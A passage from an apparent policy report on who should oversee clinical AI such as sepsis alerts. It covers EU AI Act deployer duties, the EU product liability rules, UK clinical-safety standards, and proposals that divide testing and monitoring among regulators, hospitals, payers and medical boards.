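Article 26 of the Act contains the hospital's duties, which Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises. For a sepsis alert, they might work like this:

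| Duty under Article 26 | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | Do not run an alert for adults on a children's ward |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Name staff who may override the alert and have time to question it |
| Keep input data relevant and representative, where the hospital controls them | Check that blood pressures arrive on time and in the right units |
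| Monitor the system, and suspend it if following the instructions may endanger patients | Stop using a faulty version and tell the developer and the regulator |
| Report serious incidents immediately | Tell the developer first, then the importer or distributor and the regulator |
| Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Save each score, alert and response |

Article 26 requires a hospital to monitor the system only "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the developer's manual partly determines how much checking the law requires. The article does not explicitly require local validation or a silent trial. Patients may not sue until years later, so a hospital should keep logs for longer than six months where data protection law allows.

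The Act entitles patients to little information about most of these tools. Hospitals will have to tell patients when they use certain systems listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage software, but not when they use an algorithm that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The Omnibus also lets hospitals use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in an algorithm when no other data would do. Unlike the American rule under Section 1557, it does not require them to look for bias. One of the strict conditions on using the data forbids passing it to anyone else. Small hospitals that want to pool results would therefore need another legal basis for sharing patients' records, or have to exchange only anonymous totals.

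### AI literacy after the Omnibus

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to every hospital that uses AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. It covers AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI in an informed way. It originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. In July 2026 the European Union replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and added that organisations need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

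Lawmakers made the change because they thought the old duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones. A hospital must still consider what its staff already know, how they will use the AI, and which patients it affects. Giving surgeons and receptionists the same online course would not meet this requirement well. But a hospital that offers sensible training probably complies even if some nurses learn little from it, and the experiments on trained physicians suggest that some nurses will learn little.

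Article 26 will set a higher standard for staff who oversee a high-risk system, because they must actually have the necessary competence. A hospital that trains to the Article 4 standard now may have to do more for those staff later.

### When the duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
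| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Triage software can be both a medical device and a listed use. For software that is both, the Omnibus specifies which assessment the developer must follow but not which starting date applies, so hospitals should plan for the earlier date.

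Older products get a long exemption. If a developer first sells a model in June 2028, a private hospital that buys the same model in 2031 will be outside the high-risk rules unless the design has changed significantly. This gives developers a reason to avoid redesigning a product even when drift has made it less accurate. The exemption is limited for public authorities, as the last row of the table shows, but the text does not make clear whether every public hospital counts as one.

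Until these duties begin, hospitals must still follow other laws. Medical software on the European market needs a CE mark, which is the developer's claim that the software meets device law. A hospital may build software for its own patients without a CE mark only under certain conditions, such as when no suitable equivalent is on the market. Data protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data and restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. National health and negligence laws also apply.

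The 2028 duties may never apply to most medical algorithms. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the medical-device regulations that would move those regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The AI Act applies directly to products covered by Section A, but only a few of its articles apply to products covered by Section B, and Article 26 is not one of them. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the proposal before it can become law.

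The Omnibus made this move for machinery but not for medical devices. It requires the Commission to write the AI Act's main requirements for developers into machinery law, but not the duties of organisations that use the machines. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, the duties in the table above would no longer apply to hospitals unless someone added them to device law. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to disapply requirements that device law already covers. This power is less of a threat to hospitals' duties because it is limited to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, and so does not cover Article 26.

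### Product liability from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. It covers products first sold or used in the EU after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that their progress varied widely and that Hungary had finished.

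The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) states that software is a product, a point on which American courts still disagree. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer whether the hospital installs the software or uses it over the internet. A hospital may also count as a manufacturer if it develops an algorithm for its own use or substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's consent. Public funding does not obviously exempt a hospital, because the directive's explanatory recitals treat products made for publicly financed services as commercial.

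A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. A sepsis alert has a similar purpose, but an alert with a sensitivity of 80% misses one in five patients with sepsis even when it works as designed. A court will have to decide how many misses the public should expect, and the developer's marketing may affect that decision.

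Several defences that might work in America will be weaker in Europe. A developer can't limit its liability to the patient through a contract with the hospital, and that liability does not shrink because a doctor also made a mistake. The licence terms that protected the developer in the Alabama case would therefore give a European developer much less protection. An indemnification clause could still make the hospital reimburse the developer, if national law allows it.

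The directive also addresses drift. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from an update they controlled, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

### Evidence and presumptions

A patient must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. European Union law makes this easier to prove.

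First, once a patient has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present technical evidence in a form people can understand. The right to disclosure applies against the defendant, so a patient who sues only the developer may have to use national procedure to get the hospital's logs.

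Second, courts must presume certain facts unless the developer disproves them:

| What the patient shows, or the developer does | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | The product was defective |
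| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for black-box algorithms. The European Union lists machine learning and innovative medical devices among the factors that can make a case too complex to prove in the ordinary way. A patient does not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes the case hard to prove. Courts still decide case by case, and the developer can dispute that the difficulties are excessive. According to Faegre Drinker, the European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, has asked the Commission for guidance on these presumptions. Businesses would pay more if courts read the presumptions generously, but they are right that national courts could interpret "likely" differently.

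The presumptions do not solve every problem of causation. In the earlier sepsis example, early treatment would have saved only about a third of the patients who died after late treatment. If the alert was defective, a court might presume that the delay caused a patient's death, since death is a typical result of untreated sepsis. The developer could reply that most such patients would have died even with early treatment. The directive helps patients who cannot explain the software much more than patients whose illness is often fatal even when treated promptly.

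### What the directive leaves to national law

The directive covers only claims that a product was defective. A patient who alleges that a doctor ignored obvious symptoms, that a hospital installed an alert without enough nurses to respond, or that it used sound software on the wrong patients must still rely on national negligence or contract law. The directive's presumptions do not apply to these claims. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

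Patients may therefore find it easier to sue the developer even when the hospital contributed more to the injury. Some countries narrow this gap between developers' and hospitals' liability. In France, for example, public hospitals are liable without fault for defective equipment they use on patients. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this rule in 2011, after a heated mattress burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery. That ruling concerned the previous directive, but the new one also preserves rights to claim on other legal grounds.

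Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim under the directive either. If an algorithm consistently gives one ethnic group lower priority, a patient in that group can claim under the directive only if a defect injured her. Otherwise, she would need to use equality or data protection law.

### Rules in the United Kingdom

The AI Act does not apply to hospitals in Great Britain. In England, organisations that deploy health software must instead follow a clinical-safety standard called DCB0160, while a companion standard, DCB0129, covers developers. DCB0160 applies to health software in general, including sepsis alerts and electronic prescribing systems.

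The hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. Before the software goes live, the hospital records in a hazard log how the software could harm patients, estimates how severe and likely each hazard is, and adds safeguards. For example, an alert might go to a nurse whose shift has ended, so the hospital could have unanswered alerts sent to the nurse in charge. The hospital then explains in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable, and reviews that reasoning after incidents or significant changes.

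DCB0160 makes a hospital consider its own wards before launch, which Article 26 does not clearly require. But it does not set a minimum accuracy or require a silent trial. A hospital may record "algorithm misses a patient" in its hazard log without anyone having measured how often that happens.

Larger changes are coming in Britain, where the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations to the government on 10 September. Two practising NHS doctors, Alastair Denniston and Henrietta Hughes, launched the report (*Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*). The Commission's earlier call for evidence received 761 responses. In every group of respondents, between 77% and 88% thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. The respondents are not a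 representative sample, but the agreement across patients, clinicians and industry is still notable. Many clinicians also did not know they could report problems with AI devices through the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's system for reporting suspected harm from medicines and devices.

Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes several of the Commission's 44 recommendations that affect hospitals directly. Contracts should state clearly what the manufacturer and the hospital are each responsible for, including who supplies each safeguard. Hospitals should train their staff, and health departments should publish guidance on what an organisation needs before it adopts AI. The Commission also wants regulation to continue after sale, so hospitals may have to collect more data on how algorithms perform.

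The British government confirmed on 6 October that it would act on all 44 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing AI devices under supervision. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists ten priorities for the next year, including stronger checks after sale and workforce training, but notes that the government's response does not immediately change the law. Hospitals can use the recommendations when they negotiate contracts, but cannot yet rely on them as legal rights.

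Northern Ireland is partly an exception. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reports that Northern Ireland also had to implement the new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. A patient injured by the same software could therefore have a stronger claim in Belfast than in Manchester.

### The WHO Europe survey

The European office of the World Health Organization surveyed governments in 2024 and 2025 and published the results in November 2025 as *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*. Fifty of the region's 53 countries answered. The region extends well beyond the EU and includes Central Asia.

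Thirty-two countries in the survey said they already used AI-assisted diagnosis, but only four had a national strategy for AI in health. Fewer than one in ten had liability standards for it, and 43 named legal uncertainty as a barrier to adoption. Governments supplied these answers themselves, and a country could report using AI because of a single pilot. The survey predates the Omnibus and the start of the new liability rules. The Product Liability Directive should reduce the uncertainty about developers' liability in EU countries, but it does not apply in the rest of the region, and the liability of doctors and hospitals still depends on national law everywhere.

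### Oversight without enough staff in Malawi

European rules are written for hospitals that have competent people to supervise their algorithms. Malawi has fewer than one doctor for every 10,000 people, compared with about 40 in the EU. Staff at the Area 25 health centre in Lilongwe, the capital, have used AI software that continuously monitors babies' heartbeats during labour and warns of danger.

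The usual alternative is for a midwife to listen to each baby's heartbeat at regular intervals. Suppose she is looking after 12 women and each check takes three minutes. One round of checks would take 36 minutes, so she could not check every woman each half-hour even if she did nothing else. If the software instead raised four alarms an hour and each took five minutes to investigate, she would spend 20 minutes an hour on them.

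The Guardian reported in 2024 that stillbirths and newborn deaths at the centre fell by 82% in the three years after it introduced the software. Training or other improvements in care may explain part of the fall, but the result makes it hard to argue that the centre should have waited until it could afford the oversight a European hospital has.

A centre like this could not easily appoint a clinical safety officer, review hundreds of records or assign a trained person to oversee every algorithm. Its midwives could still record when nobody was free to answer an alarm and when a baby was in trouble but no alarm sounded. A larger hospital could review those cases and a sample of the other recordings each month, if someone pays for its staff's time.

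## Who should set the rules?

The health centre in Lilongwe could record what its software missed, but it would need a larger hospital to review the cases. Small hospitals elsewhere similarly depend on outsiders, so someone has to decide who does which part of the checking. In 2017 Price proposed dividing the work between the regulator and the people who use and pay for algorithms.

### Price's case against traditional FDA review

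The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Developers of low-risk devices mostly register them and report harm. They usually show that a moderate-risk device is equivalent to an approved one, and they have to take a high-risk device through full premarket approval. When Price wrote *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, the FDA had proposed applying these classes to complex laboratory tests, and it counted "non-transparent algorithms" among the features that made a test riskier. He expected many black-box algorithms to end up in the highest class.

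He objected that an algorithm's opacity does not determine how dangerous it is. An opaque algorithm that predicts baldness from a large number of genes could hardly hurt anyone, while a simple insulin calculator with a mistake in its formula could kill. Strict review would also be expensive. He cited an estimate that the FDA's plan would raise regulatory costs for laboratory tests tenfold to a hundredfold. Patents protect algorithms less well than they protect drugs. He also doubted that the FDA had the expertise to carry out the review.

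His other main worry was that approval would make an algorithm hard to update. Suppose software helps a crowded hospital decide whom to discharge, and later data show that one of its factors mattered only among the patients the software was trained on. The developer ought to remove that factor, but under the standard process this might require new trials and a new application.

Price wanted the FDA to stay involved because lightly regulated products had performed badly. In one study, two-thirds of apps for calculating insulin doses risked giving a wrong dose. Laboratories ran more than 150,000 genetic tests to predict patients' response to statins before researchers confirmed that the gene variant was unrelated to that response. The blood-testing company Theranos kept its methods secret until a journalist, and then federal inspectors, found that its tests were unreliable.

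He therefore proposed lighter review before sale, combined with much stronger monitoring afterwards. Review before sale would be stricter for algorithms that influence decisions such as whether to operate. The FDA would start with a tentative policy and revise it as evidence came in. He admitted that tentative policies tend to become permanent, and that monitoring after sale had a poor record because much of it was voluntary and the FDA lacked the resources to enforce the rest.

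Some of what he feared did not happen. Nearly all AI devices have avoided full premarket approval, and developers can now get planned changes approved in advance. But in August 2026 the FDA was still asking who should monitor the devices.

### What developers would disclose, and to whom

Under Price's plan, a developer could sell an algorithm only if it disclosed how it built the algorithm, what data it used and, as far as anyone knew, how the algorithm worked. The FDA would pass this information to hospitals, clinicians and insurers, and help them share what they learned after the sale. Price thought this would probably need a new law.

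Hospitals would examine an algorithm before buying it and watch it in use. Insurers would refuse to pay for algorithms that performed badly. Price thought individual clinicians should not be the main reviewers, but their specialty societies could write guidelines. For example, the American College of Radiology could advise its members on choosing software that finds tumours. All these groups would report back to the FDA. Price called this collaborative governance, and thought developers would find it harder to win over several groups with different interests than to win over a single agency.

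Disclosure would make it easier for competitors to copy an algorithm. Price suggested delaying disclosure, much as patent offices publish applications after 18 months. He also suggested letting reviewers examine the data if they agreed not to use it to build a rival product. A delay would protect developers but leave hospitals without the information in the first months of use, when they have the fewest results of their own. Restricting how reviewers use the data seems the better compromise.

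ONC's model cards briefly gave hospitals something close to this. Clinicians rarely opened them, but that is not a strong objection to Price's plan, because he expected hospitals and insurers to do most of the reading.

### Do these reviewers have the skill and the motive?

Disclosure would give providers and insurers the information they lack, but not the expertise to use it. Price described hospitals as large, sophisticated organisations, which is true of Duke but not of a hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and nobody on staff who can analyse the data. Hospitals might test more if they had better information. The gaps in their testing in 2024 don't rule this out, because developers had until the end of that year to meet ONC's disclosure rules.

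Hospitals also have mixed motives. They want to avoid harming patients, but they pay for the testing themselves, and managers who championed a purchase may be reluctant to find fault with it. Hospital groups have told the FDA that monitoring is the manufacturers' job. Clinicians seem more eager to take part. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 85% of physicians wanted to be consulted about or directly involved in decisions to adopt AI, and 88% considered solid validation of safety and efficacy critical. But doctors who want a say may still lack the time or training to judge a validation study.

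Insurers' motives are the weakest part of the plan. Price expected them to favour algorithms that reduce costs by improving treatment, but the savings may come after the patient has changed insurer. Suppose an insurer pays $100 for each use of an algorithm that saves an average of $200 in treatment five years later. If 15% of its members leave each year, only 44% will still be with it by then, so it can expect to save about $89 and lose $11 per use, even though the algorithm saves the health system a net $100.

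Insurers can also save money by refusing care, so they are not neutral judges of software that recommends expensive treatment. Some use algorithms to decide what to cover. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* cites a 2025 survey in which 61% of physicians were alarmed by insurers' growing reliance on AI to decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas now prohibit insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary, according to Journal of Medical Regulation's *News & Notes*.

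Price noted that insurers often follow the FDA's decisions, which creates a serious gap in his plan. If the FDA reviews algorithms more lightly because it expects insurers to check them, and insurers pay for whatever the FDA lets through, nobody does the checking that the FDA left to insurers.

He also argued that competing insurers might as well formally share what they learned, because clinicians deal with several insurers and would spread the news anyway once developers stopped imposing non-disclosure agreements. This could work for an algorithm that fails obviously, but not for a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75%, which no clinician is likely to notice.

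### Independent testing laboratories

Outside experts could fill the gap by testing algorithms. Price, who had developed the idea with Roger Ford, thought that independent experts could verify an algorithm if they had access to the information used to build it. In 2024 Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a network of independent testing laboratories. Such a network could test an algorithm on patients from several kinds of hospital, so a small hospital could learn how the algorithm performs at similar hospitals without paying for a full validation.

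Critics of such laboratories worry about conflicts of interest. Leading hospitals and technology companies have much of the data and expertise a laboratory needs, but many also develop or invest in algorithms. A laboratory that depends on developers' fees also has a reason to please those developers.

Even honest laboratories could produce misleading results if developers choose which laboratories to use and which results to publish. Suppose a poor algorithm has a 20% chance of passing a laboratory's test by luck. A developer that tries five laboratories has a 67% chance of passing at least one test, and can then advertise that result. To prevent this, a regulator could assign the laboratory, register every test before it begins and publish all the results.

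The other objection is that a laboratory's results may not apply to a particular hospital. If the network draws its patients from leading medical centres, it will repeat the contextual bias that Price warned about. Including rural and community hospitals would help, provided the laboratory reports each site's results separately. But a laboratory can't determine whether a hospital's nurses will have time to answer the alerts. A certificate could do harm if hospitals skipped their own checks because of it.

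By the end of 2026, other programmes had taken on parts of this work. The Joint Commission's certificate cannot replace a laboratory because it does not assess products. ECRI's project to measure devices in use comes closer, and because the FDA is the client, developers cannot try different evaluators until they get a favourable result. But ECRI is studying devices that hospitals already use, so the project will not help the first hospital to buy a new one.

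### Medical boards and the November 2026 proceedings

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the American boards that license and discipline physicians, but its guidance does not bind them. Its advice on AI covers education, human accountability, consent and privacy, liability, work with experts, and ethics (FSMB, 2024).

The FSMB's report holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm, according to JD Supra. Law360 reports that this applies even if a hospital or another employer supplies the software. How far a board should hold the physician accountable depends on the tool's risk, which is low for administrative software and high for clinical decision support. The FSMB also recommended that providers be open about their use of AI and that boards write clear guidance on telling patients about it, according to TechTarget.

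This position always gives a patient someone to hold to account, and it prevents a careless doctor from blaming the software. But it is hard to defend when the hospital requires a black-box tool and the doctor has neither the information nor the time to question it. The AMA's October 2026 guidance on agentic AI, which Kallur describes, instead divides accountability among everyone involved.

The two organisations later held a joint forum and released its proceedings on 12 November 2026. The announcement, which cfelixcpa (2026) reposted as *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, lists the priorities as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. AMA's *AI and the Practice of Medicine* says the resulting report examines physicians' responsibility and accountability for patient care. The inclusion of liability suggests that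 the FSMB's 2024 position had not settled the matter. But proceedings do not change the law, and a state board can still follow that position when it disciplines a doctor.

More specific advice may come from a group that the FSMB set up in May 2026. The group's task is to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, with particular emphasis on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation*, 2026). It will also consider state programmes that waive normal rules, as Utah's does.

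Medical licensing boards have little power over clinical algorithms. They can suspend a doctor's licence, but an algorithm has none, and the AMA has adopted a policy against giving it one, according to the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* Most members of Utah's licensing board wanted Doctronic's pilot suspended, but the state refused. Boards can do much more if the law gives them a say before a pilot starts.

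In relying on physicians, the FSMB also assumes that their supervision makes care safer, which some people doubt will remain true. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a *JAMA* opinion article predicting that, in the thinking parts of medicine, AI alone will probably do better than physicians, whether or not they use AI. This is a forecast rather than a trial result, and the article's writers include Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who run a health-technology company and a venture capital firm. If the forecast is right about some tasks, making doctors answerable for the software would add little safety there, and boards will need another way to protect patients.

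### How the candidates compare

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI. Laws exist, but some responsibilities are either not clearly assigned or not carried out. The table compares the candidates for filling this vacuum.

| Candidate | Access to information | Technical competence | Freedom from conflicts | Reach to small providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
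| National regulators | Can demand developers' files but see little of daily use | Good, but stretched | No stake in sales, though open to political pressure | Wide for medical devices, poor for other software |
| Accreditors | Can inspect a hospital's records but not the algorithm | Better on hospital procedures than on software | Hospitals pay their fees | Good for accredited hospitals, poor for small clinics |
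| Medical boards | Complaints and records about individual doctors | Good on conduct, limited on software | Doctors often judge other doctors | Every licensed doctor, but not the hospital |
| Specialty societies | Published studies and members' experience | Strong on the clinical task | Members may lose work to AI | Anyone can use their guidelines |
| Payers | Claims, plus whatever they require before paying | Varies | Gain when care costs less | Almost every provider that bills them |
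| Courts | Can order disclosure, but only after someone sues | Depend on expert witnesses | Strong | Poor, because few injured patients sue |
| Developers | Best on the algorithm, weak on patients' outcomes | Strongest on the software | Weakest | Every customer |
| Individual hospitals | Best on their own patients and staff | From excellent to almost none | Have already paid for the product | Their own patients only |

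The people who know most about an algorithm, its developers and the hospitals that bought it, usually have a stake in it. A judge has no stake but sees the evidence years later. Whoever sets the rules must therefore be able to get information from developers and hospitals without letting them decide what it means. A national regulator comes closest to meeting this requirement for the product itself. An accreditor or a payer is better placed to set rules for its use on the ward, since a hospital needs accreditation and income.

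### Central rules or local discretion?

The best argument for central rules is that many facts about an algorithm are the same everywhere. If the developer trained it to predict costs instead of illness, one competent reviewer can find this fault on behalf of every hospital in the country. It makes little sense for a thousand hospitals to each look for it, particularly when the smallest are likely to miss it. A national regulator can also warn all of them on the same day.

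When states set different rules, a hospital group working in several states may have to write a separate policy for each. More than 12 states passed laws on health-care AI in a single year, according to the Journal of Medical Regulation. The AMA warned a Senate committee that fragmented or duplicative rules could hinder AI adoption, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities* reports.

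The case for local discretion is that hospitals differ in how accurate the same software is and in how many staff they have to check its alerts. In the invented example at the start, 30% of alerts were right at one hospital and 14% at the other. A national rule that at least 25% of alerts must be right would allow the software at the first hospital and ban it at the second. Yet the second might have enough nurses to check seven patients for each one who is ill, while the first might not have enough to check three or four.

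A bad threshold set by a regulator also applies to every hospital, whereas one hospital's mistake harms only its own patients. Price cited Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel, legal scholars who favour giving local bodies authority, measuring their results and adopting whatever works best. This approach is attractive for a new technology, but it works only if hospitals record their results. If hospitals try ten ways of using a sepsis alert and none of them does so, nobody learns which way works best.

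National rules should cover what stays the same when the software moves from one hospital to another, such as disclosure, evidence of accuracy and notice of updates. Each hospital should decide whether to use the software, where to set the alert threshold and who responds to alerts. Hospitals should be free to set stricter rules than the national ones, but not looser ones.

### Who should do what

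Specialty societies are best placed to set training standards, because they know what a radiologist or an emergency doctor must be able to do when the software is wrong or switched off. Hospitals should then teach staff how the software performs locally. The FSMB has already recommended requiring continuing education on AI, according to CLEAR's *FSMB recommendations on use of AI in clinical care*, and the AMA plans to write model learning objectives for medical education. Boards could make continuing education worthwhile by accepting only courses that test doctors on cases where the software is wrong. The main objection is that societies may protect their members' jobs. Radiologists could, for instance, keep requiring two readers for scans that need only one. Societies should therefore publish their evidence and include patients and other professions on their panels.

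In the United States, Medicare should be mainly responsible for payment, because it can reach small hospitals and attach conditions to the money. In their joint roadmap, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society call on payers and policymakers to align payment with outcomes. But a payer may favour whatever costs it least, so Medicare should publish its criteria and pay for testing and reporting, while leaving someone else to judge an algorithm's accuracy.

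Independent laboratories should do most of the testing before an algorithm is used, and the FDA should set the standards. These laboratories can afford expertise that a small hospital cannot, and the FDA can require developers of medical devices to cooperate. For software that the FDA doesn't regulate, Medicare could make a laboratory report a condition of any separate payment. The strongest objection is still that laboratory results may not apply to a particular hospital or may become outdated, so each hospital would also need to do a short local check.

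Monitoring has to start in the hospital, because only the hospital can readily find out which patients turned out to be ill. It should send its counts to the developer and to an independent organisation that pools them, and accreditors should check that it does. TechTarget reports that the AMA wants AI-driven clinical review tools audited every year and after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. Pooled results could reasonably be reviewed on the same schedule, though the hospital should also check any high-risk alert itself every month. The main objection is the cost to small hospitals, which a flat payment from Medicare could cover.

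Discipline should depend on who made the mistake. Medical boards should deal with a doctor's conduct, accreditors and state health departments with a hospital's, and the FDA with unsafe devices, while courts compensate patients. Each body may blame someone outside its authority, leaving nobody to act. Before judging a doctor, a board could reduce that risk by finding out whether the hospital gave her the time, information and freedom to reject the software's advice. A doctor who prescribed a dangerous dose without opening the patient's record deserves discipline. If she had only two minutes, no access to the software's known faults and a manager who criticised every override, the board should also refer the case to the hospital's accreditor.
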